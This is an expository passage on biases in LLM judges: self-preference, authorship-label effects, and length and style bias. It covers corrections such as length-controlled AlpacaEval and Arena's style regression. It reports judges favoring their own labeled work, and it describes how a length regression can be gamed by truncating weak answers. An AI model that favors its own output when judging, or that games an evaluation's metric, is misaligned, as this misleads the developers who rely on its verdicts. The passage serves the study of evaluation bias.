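When Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style, the judges identified their own answers more often and also chose their own wrong answers more often. The researchers had expected the opposite, and if wording reveals the author, a thorough rewrite should hide the author better than swapping in two synonyms.

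Their explanation is that once the style is the same, the judge prefers the answer it agrees with. A judge that chose option C when it took the test tends to prefer the explanation for C. A rewrite can't hide which option the explanation supports unless it changes the answer. This may not be self-preference, since the judge would presumably also favor another model's argument for C. Alternatively, the judges may have weakened the rival's argument when they paraphrased it, because they had rejected that view. The human raters checked the synonyms but not these paraphrases.

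Style still affected the stronger judges' choices. In a further test, the researchers swapped the explanations, so that the rival's correct option appeared with the judge's explanation and the judge's wrong option appeared with the rival's explanation. The three stronger judges then chose the correct option more often, while the two weaker ones did worse.

Programs allow a stricter check on quality, because a rewritten program can be run. Qwen3-Coder restyled wrong programs by two Llama models without changing the comments, and the researchers discarded the 2% that no longer gave the same output. The two judges, each paired with six rival models, became more accurate in 8 of the 12 pairings and less accurate in none. However, some pairings probably had very few verdicts. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy against one rival rose from 66.7% to 83.3%, the same change that one more correct verdict out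 of six would produce.

The rewriting model also adds its own style. Qwen3-Coder was a sensible choice for Llama judges, but Llama 3.3 70B supplied the synonyms for several Llama judges, and judges tend to favor text from their own family. If one model rewrites both answers, its style appears in both and should mostly cancel out. Mahbub and Feng rewrote only one answer at a time and list changing both as future work, so their experiment does not fully test style matching.

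### True and false author labels

Rewriting text to hide its style, however well it is done, does not prevent bias if the prompt reveals the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* measured the effect of authorship labels alone, with ten judges including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To remove style as a factor, the researchers had each model choose 20 of 200 ready-made story ingredients, such as an event or a character, instead of writing text. The judges then rated the selections from 1 to 7.

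The models had recognizable tastes. A simple classifier identified which of the ten had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Yet without labels the judges showed no self-preference on average, once the researchers had accounted for the quality of the selections and left out two judges that, on every criterion, gave one of two neighboring scores at least 81% of the time. (Individual judges still leaned in different directions.)

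The researchers then paired selections that a judge had rated almost equally, one its own and one another model's, and presented each with a true label and with a false one. These are the average scores:

| Who made the selection | Labeled "your own selection" | Labeled as another language model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The authorship label changed scores by about 0.43 points, and the real author made practically no difference. Six judges raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labeled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labeled as another model's.

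When the judges reviewed research proposals that Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a uniform style, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility. The overall score rose by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale.

Blind judging is therefore worthwhile and adds no expense. It is hardest to arrange when a model reviews and revises its own draft, because the conversation shows who wrote it. A developer who can't remove the labels could give both answers the same label. The label's effect was about equal for the judge's own selections and for others', so it should largely cancel out in a comparison. But the judges in this study rated one selection at a time, and nobody has shown that the label has as much effect when judges compare two. Blind judging also doesn't remove the style of ordinary text, which these selections lacked.

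### Correcting for length afterwards

A developer can also let the judge compare unequal answers, without rewriting them, and then estimate what its verdict would have been if they had been alike. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known example. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of answers also written by GPT-4 Turbo. Developers could raise a model's win rate just by having it write longer answers.

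The correction is a regression fitted to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = θ + φ·tanh(D/s) + ψ·γ

Here θ is the model's strength relative to the opponent, D is how much longer the model's answer is, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The weight φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. Because tanh levels off, a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term allows for instructions on which the opponent is unusually strong or weak. The researchers get the corrected win rate by setting D to zero and averaging over the instructions.

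Suppose θ is 0.06, φ is 0.69, and the model's answer to an average instruction is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76,

- before correction, z = 0.06 + 0.69 × 0.76 = 0.58, and the model wins 64% of the time
- after correction, z = 0.06, and it wins 51.5% of the time

I chose these numbers to resemble a real case, the verbose version of GPT-4 Turbo in this table:

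| Model | Instruction about length | Win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Be concise | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | None | 15.7% | 25.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | Give as much detail as possible | 24.4% | 30.3% |

The length correction removes most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from writing more, but Claude 2.1 still gains 5 points. Claude's remaining gain may be leftover bias, or its detailed answers may have been better. The correction also raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though a difference that size could be chance (p = 0.07).

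A regression that adjusts for length can be gamed in ways that actually matching lengths can't. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only the good ones that were about as long as the opponent's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted 25.9% for answers of equal length. Adding a penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

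The same weakness can appear without cheating. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both short and long answers from every model. If a model always writes more than its opponent, the data can't show how it would perform at equal length. AlpacaEval does not check for this.

### Style adjustment on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena adopted a similar correction for human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the log-odds of A beating B are

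(β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The β terms are the models' strengths. The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages, each divided by their total and then normalized. Dividing by the total makes 40 words against 20 count as a much bigger difference than 520 against 500.

Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, against 0.031 for lists and less for the others. If normalizing gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, then an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time against an equally strong rival. That was enough to move some models a long way:

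| Model | Rank from votes alone | Rank after style adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and tone. Tone is closer to flattery than length or formatting is. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. When the regression also included length and formatting, a positive tone still helped, but only slightly (a weight of 0.029 for very positive answers, against 0.238 for length). Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

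The leaderboard, now called Arena, still adds terms to its regression for newly discovered biases. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ongoing chat. In these comparisons, people favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to, so the regression now has a term for each bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a second leaderboard, which adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

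The appropriate weights vary by task, however. Arena went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. As with order effects, a developer who corrects a judge's verdicts should estimate the weights on the task being judged.

### When style is part of quality

A longer answer often contains more information, and a list can make instructions easier to follow, yet these tests assume that length and formatting shouldn't count. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether a GPT-4 judge rewards length itself. An answer pasted three times in a row lost to a single copy more often than it won. Long answers full of unrelated details also lost. The judge apparently favored added information rather than added words, at least when the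 padding was this obvious.

They therefore matched lengths before the judging. GPT-4 wrote reference answers in five ranges, from under 200 words to 800–1,000, and the judge compared each new answer with the reference from the same range. People voted on the comparisons too. The new answers also came from GPT-4, under different instructions:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, usual reference | Judge, usual reference, corrected by regression | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
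|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that regression is unreliable because the corrected figures differ from the human votes in the first column by 7 to 24 points. That comparison is unfair, since the regression estimates results at equal length and those people were voting on answers of unequal length. The corrected figures differ from the human votes on matched answers by only 2 to 10 points. Matching still did better, with the judge about 1 point from the human figure in every row.

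The people in this study also preferred longer answers, choosing the concise ones 11% of the time against the usual reference and 30% against one of similar length. A developer who wants to predict which answer users will choose should probably not correct for length, and the uncorrected judge was within about 5 points of people on the ordinary comparisons. Correction makes more sense for a developer who wants to know whether a model has improved in ways other than length. When Hu and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model before and after training on preferences, its win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 with length-matched references, so most of the improvement did not come from writing more.

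Matching lengths also has a drawback. A reference written to fill 900 words may be worse than one that is only as long as it needs to be, which would make any long answer compared with it look better than it is.

### What matching leaves out

Neither matching nor regression corrects for features that nobody measured. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes it both longer and better. If the regression has no term for reasoning, it attributes some of the benefit of reasoning to length, and the correction then wrongly removes that benefit from the model's score. To address this, LMSYS proposed randomized trials that would deliberately change an answer's length or formatting, as the rewriting experiments do.

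Some evidence suggests that an imperfect correction still helps. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* adjusts the scores reward models give to single answers, without asking the models to compare two answers. It estimates the average score of answers of similar length and subtracts it. For example, if answers of about 400 words average 6 and answers of about 100 words average 5, a long answer that scored 6.2 gets 0.2 and a short one that scored 5.5 gets 0.5, so the short one wins. Across 33 reward models, this raised performance on RewardBench by 3.11 on average. Because RewardBench has known preferences, the correction must have helped the models choose the better answer, not just made them indifferent to length.

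Self-preference is harder to correct in this way. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues suggest adding terms for other biases to their regression, but a term for the judge's own text can't work with a single judge. Only one model on the leaderboard is the judge's own, so the regression can't distinguish favoritism toward that model from real strength without verdicts from several judges. In their data, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus gave it 32.7% and 28.2%. But Mistral Large also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 10 to 12 points more than the other two judges did, so only part of its higher score for itself looks like favoritism.

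In the experiment closest to a well-designed personality test, an unrelated model would rewrite both answers in the same style and at the same length, and people would check that neither had lost any content. The judge would score the answers separately and compare them, both before and after the rewriting. None of these studies did all of this, so it is still unclear whether matching style and length is enough by itself.
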